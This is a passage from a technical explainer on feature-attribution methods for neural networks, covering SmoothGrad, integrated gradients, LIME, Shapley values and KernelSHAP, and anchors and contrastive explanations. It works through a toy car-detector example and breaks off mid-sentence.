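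Some of this flatness comes from explaining a probability, which can't go above 1. We can avoid that limit by converting the probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The fireboat's log-odds are about 10. Dividing the gradient by p(1 − p) gives the gradient of the log-odds, and gradient times input then adds up to about 1.2. This is a big improvement, but it still leaves most of the evidence for the fireboat unexplained.

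### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient heatmaps also tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas that seem irrelevant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the slope may fluctuate sharply over distances too small to see. In one example, they changed a photograph so slightly that nobody could tell the two versions apart. The network classified every step in between correctly, yet the slopes for one pixel changed considerably along the way. They therefore add random noise to the photograph n times and average the resulting heatmaps:

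M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

M is the ordinary gradient map, and σ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies.

The evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. The researchers inspected 200 photographs and found its maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, but they had no correct answers to compare the maps with. Display choices also affect how the maps look. A few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and without a cap on these values, the map can be almost entirely black. A clean map could still be unfaithful to the network, so other researchers test heatmaps by randomising the network's weights.

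SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. With 20% noise on the car detector, the two headlights would add up to less than 1 in only about one of every 5,000 noisy copies, so an average over 50 copies would almost certainly still give each headlight a slope of 0.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses SmoothGrad with similar settings, adding 5% to 20% noise and averaging about 50 copies. It also says that nobody yet knows whether the speckle reflects something real about the network or is a flaw of the gradient method. If the speckle is real, SmoothGrad makes the heatmap easier to read by removing accurate information about the network.

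### Adding up slopes along a path

*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with saturation by measuring the slope at many points between the baseline x′ and the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, increasing α gradually brightens the photograph. The formula averages the slope over these brightness levels and multiplies the average by the total change in the input. In the fireboat photograph, the probability rose mostly at low brightness, where the largest slopes were on the boat and its spout of water.

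For the car detector with baseline (0, 0, 0), the point at fraction α is (α, α, α), and the headlights add up to 2α. The slope for each headlight is 1 until α reaches one half, and 0 after that:

IG₁ = IG₂ = ∫₀^½ 1 dα + ∫_½^1 0 dα = 0.5

IG₃ = ∫₀¹ 0.5 dα = 0.5

The attributions (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) add up to the full score of 1.5. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change.

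In practice, a program averages the slope at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation system needed up to 1,000. Completeness gives the user an easy way to check whether there are enough points. With only five evenly spaced points on the car detector (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), each headlight would get 0.4 and the total would be 1.3, so the user would know to add more.

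Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method around two requirements. The first is *sensitivity*, which means that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail this requirement for min(x, 5), for example. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 8, the output rises by 5, but the slope at 8 is 0. Integrated gradients attributes the full increase of 5 to x.

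The second requirement is implementation invariance, which DeepLIFT fails. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks that compute the same function:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both networks output 1, and integrated gradients gives the attributions (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network but (2, −1) for the second. Both DeepLIFT answers are complete, since each sums to 1, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

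The method has helped find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a given biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule got identical attributions even though their neighbours were different. This led the researchers to a design flaw that made the network treat atoms alike if they had the same type and the same number of each kind of bond. In a system that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the attributions showed that the name "charles" pushed the system towards "yes or no".

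### Choosing the baseline and the path

Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black image as the baseline for photographs because its score is near zero and it contains no signal. But the formula multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − xᵢ′, which is 0 for any black pixel. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, give the example of a blackbird, whose black feathers cannot get any credit even if the network recognises the bird by them. Gradient times input has the same flaw. Smilkov and colleagues add that multiplying by the image can make a heatmap look sharper simply because the photograph has sharp edges.

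The path is also a choice. Any route from the baseline to the input gives complete attributions if one adds up the slopes along it. Changing the baseline or the path can completely change the explanation of the car detector:

| Baseline | Path | First headlight | Second headlight | Road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 0) | First headlight, then second, then road | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
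| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Straight line | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average over (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) | Straight line | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With the halfway baseline in the third row, two half-visible headlights already reach the ceiling of 1, so saturation hides the headlights again, as it does with plain gradients.

Several researchers have proposed replacements for the black baseline, and Lundstrom and colleagues review them. A tutorial for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, averages the results from a black and a white baseline, so that black pixels can get credit from the white one. Erion and colleagues object that black or white images are unlike anything in the training data, so they average over baselines taken from the training images instead. Lundstrom and colleagues show that completeness still holds for such averages, but the attributions now add up to the score minus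 the *average* baseline score. In the last row of the table, this is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75.

Other proposals change the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that speckled heatmaps come from noise that builds up along the straight line, so they choose a path that reduces it. Xu and colleagues worry that a baseline brings in new information, so they start from a blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpen it. A blurred blackbird is still dark, but its pixels change as the picture sharpens, so they can get credit.

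These fixes serve different purposes, and none is correct for all of them. A black baseline compares the photograph with a black image, while a set of training images compares it with typical photographs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices like these, and that researchers should report them with every heatmap.

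Even with the baseline and path fixed, a tiny change to the input can sometimes shift all the credit from one input to another. Suppose the headlight term were max(x₁, x₂), so that either headlight is still enough on its own. With a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 0.99, integrated gradients along the straight line assigns all the credit to the first headlight, but swapping the two values moves it all to the second. If the inputs are equal, the method isn't defined, because the slopes don't exist anywhere along the line. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that integrated gradients can be unstable in this way for networks with ReLU or max units.

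### Is the straight line special?

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with a mathematical argument. They claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, *linearity* and the *dummy* axiom. Linearity requires that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The dummy axiom requires that an input that never affects the output gets zero credit. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

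Both claims were wrong as stated. The first relied on a theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's score can fall as an input rises, so attributions for networks have to allow negative values. Lundstrom and colleagues show that allowing negative values also allows paths that double back on themselves. They repair the result by adding an axiom that no input may get negative credit if the score never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their final values. Even then, the axioms also allow averages over several paths. Lerma and Lucas disproved the second claim in 2021 by finding other single paths that treat interchangeable inputs equally.

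Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, strengthen the argument by proving that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies any one of four different sets of axioms. One set requires, among other things, that attributions stay the same when an input changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. It also requires *proportionality*, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input must get credit in proportion to its value.

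Proportionality makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund, but it is harder to justify for headlights. If the first headlight is fully visible and the second only half visible, the straight line gives them 2/3 and 1/3 of a point. But only the first would have reached the ceiling alone, so someone could reasonably want to give it even more. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that this axiom looks more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning, and they think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist. Their proofs are useful to someone who already wants a particular set of properties, but they don't establish which properties to want. A theorem also shows that methods with both completeness and linearity are limited in what their scores can reveal.

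### Estimating gradients from queries

Someone who can only submit inputs and read scores can still estimate a gradient by nudging one input value at a time, but this takes many queries. The fireboat classifier takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 values. Estimating one gradient would take 150,529 queries, including one for the original picture, whereas someone with access to the network needs only a single backward pass. Integrated gradients with 50 points would take about 7.5 million queries.

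Adding random noise to the input is another way to estimate a heatmap. If u is a random picture drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average of (F(x + σu) − F(x)) · u/σ over many such pictures approaches the heatmap that SmoothGrad would produce with noise level σ. Each noisy copy takes one query, but the estimate converges slowly. If the score is roughly linear over the range of the noise, the error after 150,000 queries would typically still be about as large as the gradient itself. Changing the pixels slightly, one at a time, would give a nearly exact answer with the same number of queries.

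Scoring regions instead of pixels takes far fewer queries. Suppose we divide the picture into a 7-by-7 grid. At each of 50 points along the path, we move all the pixels in one region slightly further towards the final photograph, record the change in the score, and do the same for the other regions. This takes 50 queries per point, or 2,500 in total, fewer than RISE usually needs. Each region's result approximates the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. The result is less detailed, because a region that contains both positive and negative evidence gets only the net amount.

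The size of the nudge also matters. The result is no longer a slope if the nudge is too large, but the change from a very small nudge may disappear when the interface rounds the score. This is most likely where the function is nearly flat, as it is for the fireboat. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible nudge to a pixel is one level. The problem is worse when an interface returns only decisions. Small nudges to the car detector's input at (1, 1, 1) always leave the answer at "yes", so the estimated gradient would be zero for the road and both headlights.

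## How is credit shared among inputs that act together?

Changing inputs one at a time misses overlapping evidence. For example, if either headlight is enough for a network to recognize a car, changing only one may barely affect the score. Changing several inputs together can reveal their combined effect, but an explanation method must then divide the change in score among them. LIME and Shapley values are the best-known ways to do this.

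### Fitting a simple model to the network

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier from queries alone. LIME fits a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the network near one input. For a photograph, LIME first groups similar neighbouring pixels into regions called superpixels. It then makes many copies of the photograph with random sets of regions greyed out, and records the network's score for each copy. For a text, it removes words instead.

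Each copy z also has a short description z′, a list with a 1 for every region that is present and a 0 for every region that is missing. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The first part measures how far g's predictions are from the network's scores f(z). The weight π(z) gives less weight to copies further from the original x, where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used weighted sums for g and capped the number of regions or words at K, which was 10 in their photograph example. A procedure called Lasso chooses the K regions, and ordinary least squares then sets their weights.

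LIME can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it correctly classified 94% of posts it hadn't seen. For one post, LIME showed that the prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

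A surrogate can only capture the effects of changes that appear in the altered copies of the input it is fitted to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out regions won't explain that model, because the tone is everywhere in the picture. They also warn that if the network is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that is faithful to it.

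The car detector, F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃, shows how this happens. Switching each input fully on or off gives eight patterns. If they all count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum is

g = 0.25 + 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃

Each slope is the average score with that input on minus the average score with it off, which is 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 for all three. Unlike occlusion, LIME therefore credits the headlights. But g predicts 1.75 for the full input, where the network's score is 1.5. On every pattern, g is off by 0.25, too high when both headlights are on or both are off, and too low when exactly one is on.

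### Why LIME's answers vary

The width of the neighbourhood, σ, can determine whether the explanation treats the headlights as important. If a pattern's weight is halved for each input it switches off, the headlights' slopes fall from 0.5 to 0.33. If the weight is instead cut to a tenth for each input, they fall to 0.09, and as the neighbourhood shrinks further they approach 0, the value that occlusion gives. The road's slope stays at 0.5 throughout.

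Random sampling is another source of variation. A weighted sum of three inputs has only four numbers to fit, so it can match any four suitable patterns exactly. Suppose one run of LIME drew (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The slopes would be (0, 1, 0.5), and x₂ would get all the headlight credit. If another run drew (1, 0, 1) instead of (0, 1, 1), the slopes would be (1, 0, 0.5). Both surrogates fit their own samples perfectly, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a stable explanation.

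Real runs use far more samples, but photographs and texts also have far more parts. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) point out that LIME's surrogate can overfit when there are few samples because, to their knowledge, implementations don't follow the standard machine-learning practice of setting some samples aside to check it. Ribeiro and colleagues had thought their method fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees and warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. An easy precaution is to run LIME several times with different random samples and see which regions keep their rank. That won't detect a problem common to all the runs, such as the influence of the fill colour that Jain and colleagues found.

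### Averaging over every order

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and nothing in the method says what a fair share of the credit would be. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for this in 1953, for games in which players earn a payoff together and have to divide it. Imagine that the players join one at a time in random order, and that each receives whatever the payoff rises by on joining. A player's *Shapley value* is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

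φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include player i, and v(S) is the payoff S earns by itself. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. To explain a network, we treat the inputs as players and let v(S), the *value function*, be the score when only the inputs in S are present.

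On the car detector, with 0 standing for a missing input, a headlight adds 1 if it joins before the other headlight and nothing if it joins after. Each happens in half of the orders, so each headlight's Shapley value is 0.5. The road always adds 0.5. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same attributions here, but the two methods can differ. If the second headlight is only half visible, the first adds 1 or 0.5 depending on the order, and the second adds 0.5 or 0. Their Shapley values are then 0.75 and 0.25, while integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3.

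The Shapley value is popular because it is the only rule based on v that satisfies four axioms: completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and *symmetry*, which requires equal credit for inputs that always contribute the same amount. Integrated gradients has corresponding properties.

Researchers first applied Shapley values to statistical models to divide a regression's goodness of fit among its inputs, which meant retraining the regression on every subset of them. In papers from 2010 and 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used Shapley values to explain single predictions. They avoided retraining by filling in the missing inputs with sampled values, much as Kononenko's earlier prediction difference analysis did for single features. They also estimated the average that defines each Shapley value instead of computing it in full.

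The method became widely known through SHAP, a software tool introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Lundberg and Lee observed that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, explain an output as a constant plus one number for each input that is present. They proved that only Shapley values give an explanation of this form with three properties. The most interesting property, *consistency*, means that an input's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

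The main practical problem is that calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score of every group of inputs, about a million groups for 20 inputs and a billion for 30. Programs therefore estimate the values from a random sample of groups, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the estimates can vary widely. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared SHAP's output with exact Shapley values for classifiers simple enough to calculate them, and found that the two almost never ranked the inputs in the same order.

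### Shapley values as a regression

Lundberg and Lee found that LIME would produce Shapley values if it used different weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, drops the complexity penalty and gives a pattern with k of the n inputs present the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of patterns with k inputs present. If k is 0 or n, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. This forces the surrogate to match the network exactly on the empty input and on the full one, both of which LIME's surrogate for the car detector missed by 0.25. The other six patterns each get a weight of 1/3. With the constant fixed at 0 and the slopes required to add up to 1.5, the best fit is 0.5 for each input.

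The weights become very uneven as the number of inputs grows. With 15 inputs, a pattern with only one present gets 1,716 times the weight of a pattern with seven present, and so does a pattern with only one missing. These extreme patterns are the most informative about individual inputs, because they show what an input does alone or what the network loses without it. LIME's weights fall as a copy gets further from the original, so LIME gives little weight to nearly empty patterns.

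Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP needs fewer queries for the same accuracy than estimating each Shapley value separately. This makes sense because every query helps to fit all the slopes at once. The regression is still exact only if it includes all 2ⁿ patterns, so for anything larger than a small table it has to use a sample of them.

### What does the score mean when an input is missing?

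Shapley's formula needs a score for every group of inputs, but a network can't run with some of its inputs missing. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common value functions, which assign these scores. A *single-reference* value replaces the missing inputs with one fixed baseline, as in the car detector above. A *marginal* value averages the output over many replacements drawn from a reference set, without regard to the inputs that remain. A *conditional* value averages only over replacements that are likely given the inputs that remain.

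Marginal and conditional values differ when inputs are correlated. Suppose a loan model gives a score of 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and ignores the applicant's postcode. In the data, half of the applicants have high incomes and live in a wealthy postcode, and the other half have low incomes and live in a poor one. The average score is 0.5, so a high-income applicant scores 0.5 above average, and the values for income and postcode must add up to that difference.

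| Value function | Nothing known | Income known | Postcode known | Both known | Credit for income | Credit for postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional version credits the postcode because knowing it is enough to predict the score, even though the model never uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard this as a serious fault. An auditor checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. In a simple model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs, they found that the conditional method also credited the other seven.

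Sundararajan and Najmi found a second weakness in the same model. Estimating a conditional value directly from data means averaging over patients who share the known measurements, and few patients share a precise measurement. If nobody else has this patient's exact blood pressure, that value alone identifies the patient. Any other unique value does the same, so the inputs all look equally informative. They report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data gave all ten inputs identical credit. Averaging over patients with similar values helps, but the credit then depends on how similar the values have to be. They prefer a single reference, which always gives zero credit to an unused input but brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

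Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, also reject the conditional version, on causal grounds. They argue that removing an input should mean intervening on it, and that an intervention on one input doesn't alter the others. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, but KernelSHAP assumes that inputs are independent and so computes marginal values. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider the software's approximation better than its theory, and think it is a mistake to try to improve the approximation by respecting correlations.

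Marginal values share a flaw with removal methods, because they depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. In the loan example, they require the model's score for a person with a high income in a poor postcode, and the training data contained no such person. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice between marginal and conditional values as a catch-22, since conditional values require a second model of how the inputs are related.

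Kumar and colleagues add that conditional values depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose the two headlights vary independently, and a table records the second one twice under different names. A conditional method now divides the headlight credit among three columns, so the first headlight's share drops from a half to a third. The detector's output for every real picture is unchanged.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. They compare a credit-risk model with a problem in biological discovery and find that a different value function works better in each. This seems the most sensible position. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the model responds to, which favours marginal values. A biologist may care more about which measurements carry information about a disease, even if the model used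 other measurements correlated with them.

Causal knowledge can also settle how to divide the credit. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders in which causes join before their effects. In the conditional example, postcode would get the full 0.5 if we believed it influenced income, and income would get the full 0.5 if we believed the reverse. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates an input's direct effect on the output from its effect through other inputs. Both approaches give a more meaningful answer if the causal assumptions are right, but we can't get those assumptions from the network.

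### High scores for irrelevant inputs

Other objections apply even when the inputs are independent. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its inputs, each of which averages zero. If any input is unknown, the expected output is zero. Only the complete set can give a nonzero expected output, so all inputs share the credit equally, even if one is 10 and another is 0.1. Kumar and colleagues trace such results to the linearity axiom, which suits models that add separate effects but has no clear justification for other models.

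Huang and Marques-Silva go further, claiming that Shapley values can rank inputs in a provably misleading order. Their test relies on *sufficient sets* of inputs: fixing the values of the inputs in such a set keeps the decision the same, whatever values the other inputs take. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set with no unnecessary members, and irrelevant otherwise.

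*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that can each be 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ is 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ is 0 and 1.5 when x₂ is 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, so x₂ is irrelevant.

The Shapley values suggest the opposite. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and learning x₂ then leaves it at 1. Learning x₂ first raises it to 1.25, and learning x₁ then lowers it to 1. The contributions of x₁ are 0.25 and −0.25, which average to a Shapley value of 0. The contributions of x₂ are 0.5 and 0, which average to 0.25.

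*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Boolean functions with any number of variables can have Shapley values that rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that an irrelevant input can have the largest score. These proofs establish that such functions exist, but not how often the problem affects large networks.

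One possible reply is that the Shapley values correctly explain why the output is 1 and not the average of 0.75, since learning x₂ does raise the expected output for anyone who doesn't yet know x₁. The example is a good argument against reading a Shapley value as a measure of what guaranteed the output, but it doesn't show that the value measures nothing.

The critics don't reject Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the value function and replaces it with one modelled on voting, in which a group of inputs wins (value 1) if it is a sufficient set and loses (value 0) otherwise. The main requirement, set out in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), is that an input should score zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-input example, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

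For the car detector, the values depend on whether the decision or the exact score must stay the same. The decision is "yes" whenever F is at least 1, and either headlight alone guarantees that, so each headlight gets 1/2 and the road gets 0. Guaranteeing the exact score of 1.5 takes the road and at least one headlight, so the road gets 2/3 and each headlight gets 1/6. This method separates the decision from the score more clearly than averaging does. However, the values no longer measure amounts of output, and confirming that a set of inputs is sufficient requires ruling out every possible change to the other inputs.

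### Substitutes and partners

A list with one number per input still cannot show that either headlight is enough. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a beetle whose wings grow long only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. When asked why a particular beetle has long wings, people tend to prefer the temperature as an explanation, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. But for a beetle with just one of the mutations, the temperature and the mutation each have a Shapley value of 1/2.

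Changing the car detector's headlight term shows what single scores lose. The table compares three versions of the detector, all with the same road term. Each outputs 1.5 when everything is present and 0 when everything is absent.

| Headlight term | Score with one headlight missing | Shapley values | Interaction of the headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
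| Each adds half: 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are needed: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |

Losing one headlight leaves the decision at "yes" in the first two versions and changes it to "no" in the third, yet the Shapley values are the same in all three. LIME's slopes are also the same if all eight patterns are weighted equally. Only the constant term differs (0.25, 0 and −0.25), and a heatmap doesn't show it.

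The last column is an *interaction score*, which measures whether two inputs do more or less together than they do separately:

v(both) − v(only the first) − v(only the second) + v(neither)

For the original detector without the road, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A negative score means the inputs are substitutes, and a positive score means they need each other. When there are other inputs, the *Shapley interaction index* averages this quantity over the groups of them that might already be present, much as the Shapley value averages single contributions. Here the road makes no difference, so the average is also −1. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Tree SHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, estimates this index.

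With the interaction reported separately, the explanation of the car detector is 1 for each headlight, 0.5 for the road and −1 for the overlap between the headlights. These scores add up to 1.5 and describe the detector correctly on all eight patterns. However, the explanation is longer. A photograph divided into 49 regions has 1,176 pairs, and pairs aren't always enough. If any one of three lights could trigger the detector, a full account also needs a score for the three together. In general, a complete description takes as many numbers as there are patterns, which makes it about as complicated as the original function.

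### One approximation, many neighbourhoods

Han and colleagues show that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients, all fit a weighted sum to the network near one input. The methods differ in how they vary that input, which defines the neighbourhood, and in whether they match the weighted sum to the network's scores or its slopes.

| Method | How it varies the input | What the weighted sum has to match |
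|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Vanishingly small random noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs | Random noise | Scores |
| Gradient times input | Scales the whole input down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the whole input by fractions from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Switches single inputs | Scores |
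| LIME | Switches random groups, with more weight on close copies | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | Switches random groups, with Shapley weights | Scores |

DeepLIFT and several methods that draw on a network's internal layers don't fit this scheme.

The scheme helps to explain why methods disagree, because two methods can both be accurate about different sets of changes. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

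Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. The weighted sum that comes closest to the network over all possible inputs has a largest error, d. If d is more than zero, any weighted sum that is accurate in one neighbourhood has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. For the car detector, d is 0.25, and the closest weighted sum is the one LIME found when all patterns counted equally. The gradient explanation, 1 + 0.5·x₃, is exact as long as the headlights stay bright, but with everything switched off it predicts 1 when the score is 0.

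The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues trained a small network to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics, then changed the inputs each method ranked as least important. When they set those inputs to zero, the methods that switch or scale inputs did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. Someone comparing explanation methods can therefore determine which one does best, perhaps without noticing, by choosing how to change the inputs.

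To help users choose a method, Han and colleagues propose that when the network is a weighted sum, the explanation should recover its weights. For continuous data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by its input. But that product is the input's contribution to the sum, so the test is better suited to users who want to know how the score would respond to a change than to those who want to know how much each input contributed to it.

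*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that one local explanation reveals nothing definite about a complex model unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for nearby inputs. LIME's users can get a little of this information themselves by measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users this figure, which would at least reveal the error of 0.25 in the car detector's explanation.

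## Which inputs are enough, and which changes reverse the decision?

An explanation can name a sufficient set of inputs instead of scoring every input. A sufficient set settles the decision whatever the other inputs are, as either headlight does in the car detector. A *reversing set* contains inputs that we can change to get a different decision. Several methods search for such sets or approximations of them, and they differ in how certain their answers are.

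### If-then rules from samples

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) replaced the weighted sum of their earlier method, LIME, with an if-then rule. One of their classifiers labelled "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gave "not" a positive weight, which could mislead a reader about a sentence containing "not good". The new method gave the rule that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the prediction is positive.

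A rule A is an *anchor* for the input x if it holds for x and its precision reaches a threshold τ:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) given that A holds for z ) ≥ τ

Here f is the classifier and z is a randomly altered copy of x. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. To alter a text, the method replaces words outside the rule with similar words. To alter a photograph, it keeps the regions named in the rule and pastes another photograph over the rest. The *coverage* of a rule is the share of altered copies to which it applies, and the method selects the anchor with the highest coverage.

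There are too many possible rules to test, so the search adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. It uses its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It needs only the model's decisions, not its scores. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

Anchors can expose strange behaviour. For one picture of a dog, a question-answering system usually answered "dog" to questions that began with "What", including one about a toenail in a flowchart. Anchors for a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again included race and sex.

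Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what models would do on new cases, and let them answer "I don't know". On income data, students who had seen one anchor got 100% of their predictions right, against 68% for those who had seen one LIME explanation. But they made predictions for only 43% of cases, against 89% with LIME. After a second explanation, their accuracy was slightly lower than with LIME on the income data (87% against 90%) but much higher on the prisoner data (96% against 73%). The main benefit of anchors seems to be that students can tell when a rule doesn't apply.

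An anchor's precision depends on how the method alters the input. Suppose the car detector is F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃, and that each headlight is independently on in 90% of the altered copies and the road is visible in 95%. The rule "if there is a road, predict yes" is right in 99% of the copies it covers, because the headlights are rarely both off. It covers 95% of the copies, while a rule about one headlight covers 90%, so the method would choose the road rule. But a road alone scores only 0.5, so the decision would be "no".

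Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments and found such conflicts in all three datasets. Truly sufficient sets can't conflict, because the same input would then have to get two different decisions.

Anchors are also less useful for borderline cases. In one example, a model classified a person as a high earner with a probability of only 0.57, and the rule needed nine conditions, including age, occupation and country. Such a rule applies to few other people and shows little except that the case was close.

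### What is present and what is missing

Heatmaps and anchors describe what an input contains, but the absence of something can also support a decision. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu, not pneumonia. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) apply this reasoning to neural networks in *Explanations based on the Missing*. Their *contrastive explanations method* looks for a *pertinent positive*, a minimal part of the input that gets the same class by itself, and a *pertinent negative*, a minimal addition that would change the class.

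If x₀ is the input, t₀ its class and δ the part or addition, the conditions are

pertinent positive: argmaxᵢ Pred(δ)ᵢ = t₀, where δ is part of x₀

pertinent negative: argmaxᵢ Pred(x₀ + δ)ᵢ ≠ t₀, where δ is missing from x₀

Pred(·)ᵢ is the score of class i, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. In Shahroudnejad's survey, the second condition also has an equals sign, which would describe additions that leave the class unchanged.

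To find a pertinent negative, the method minimises

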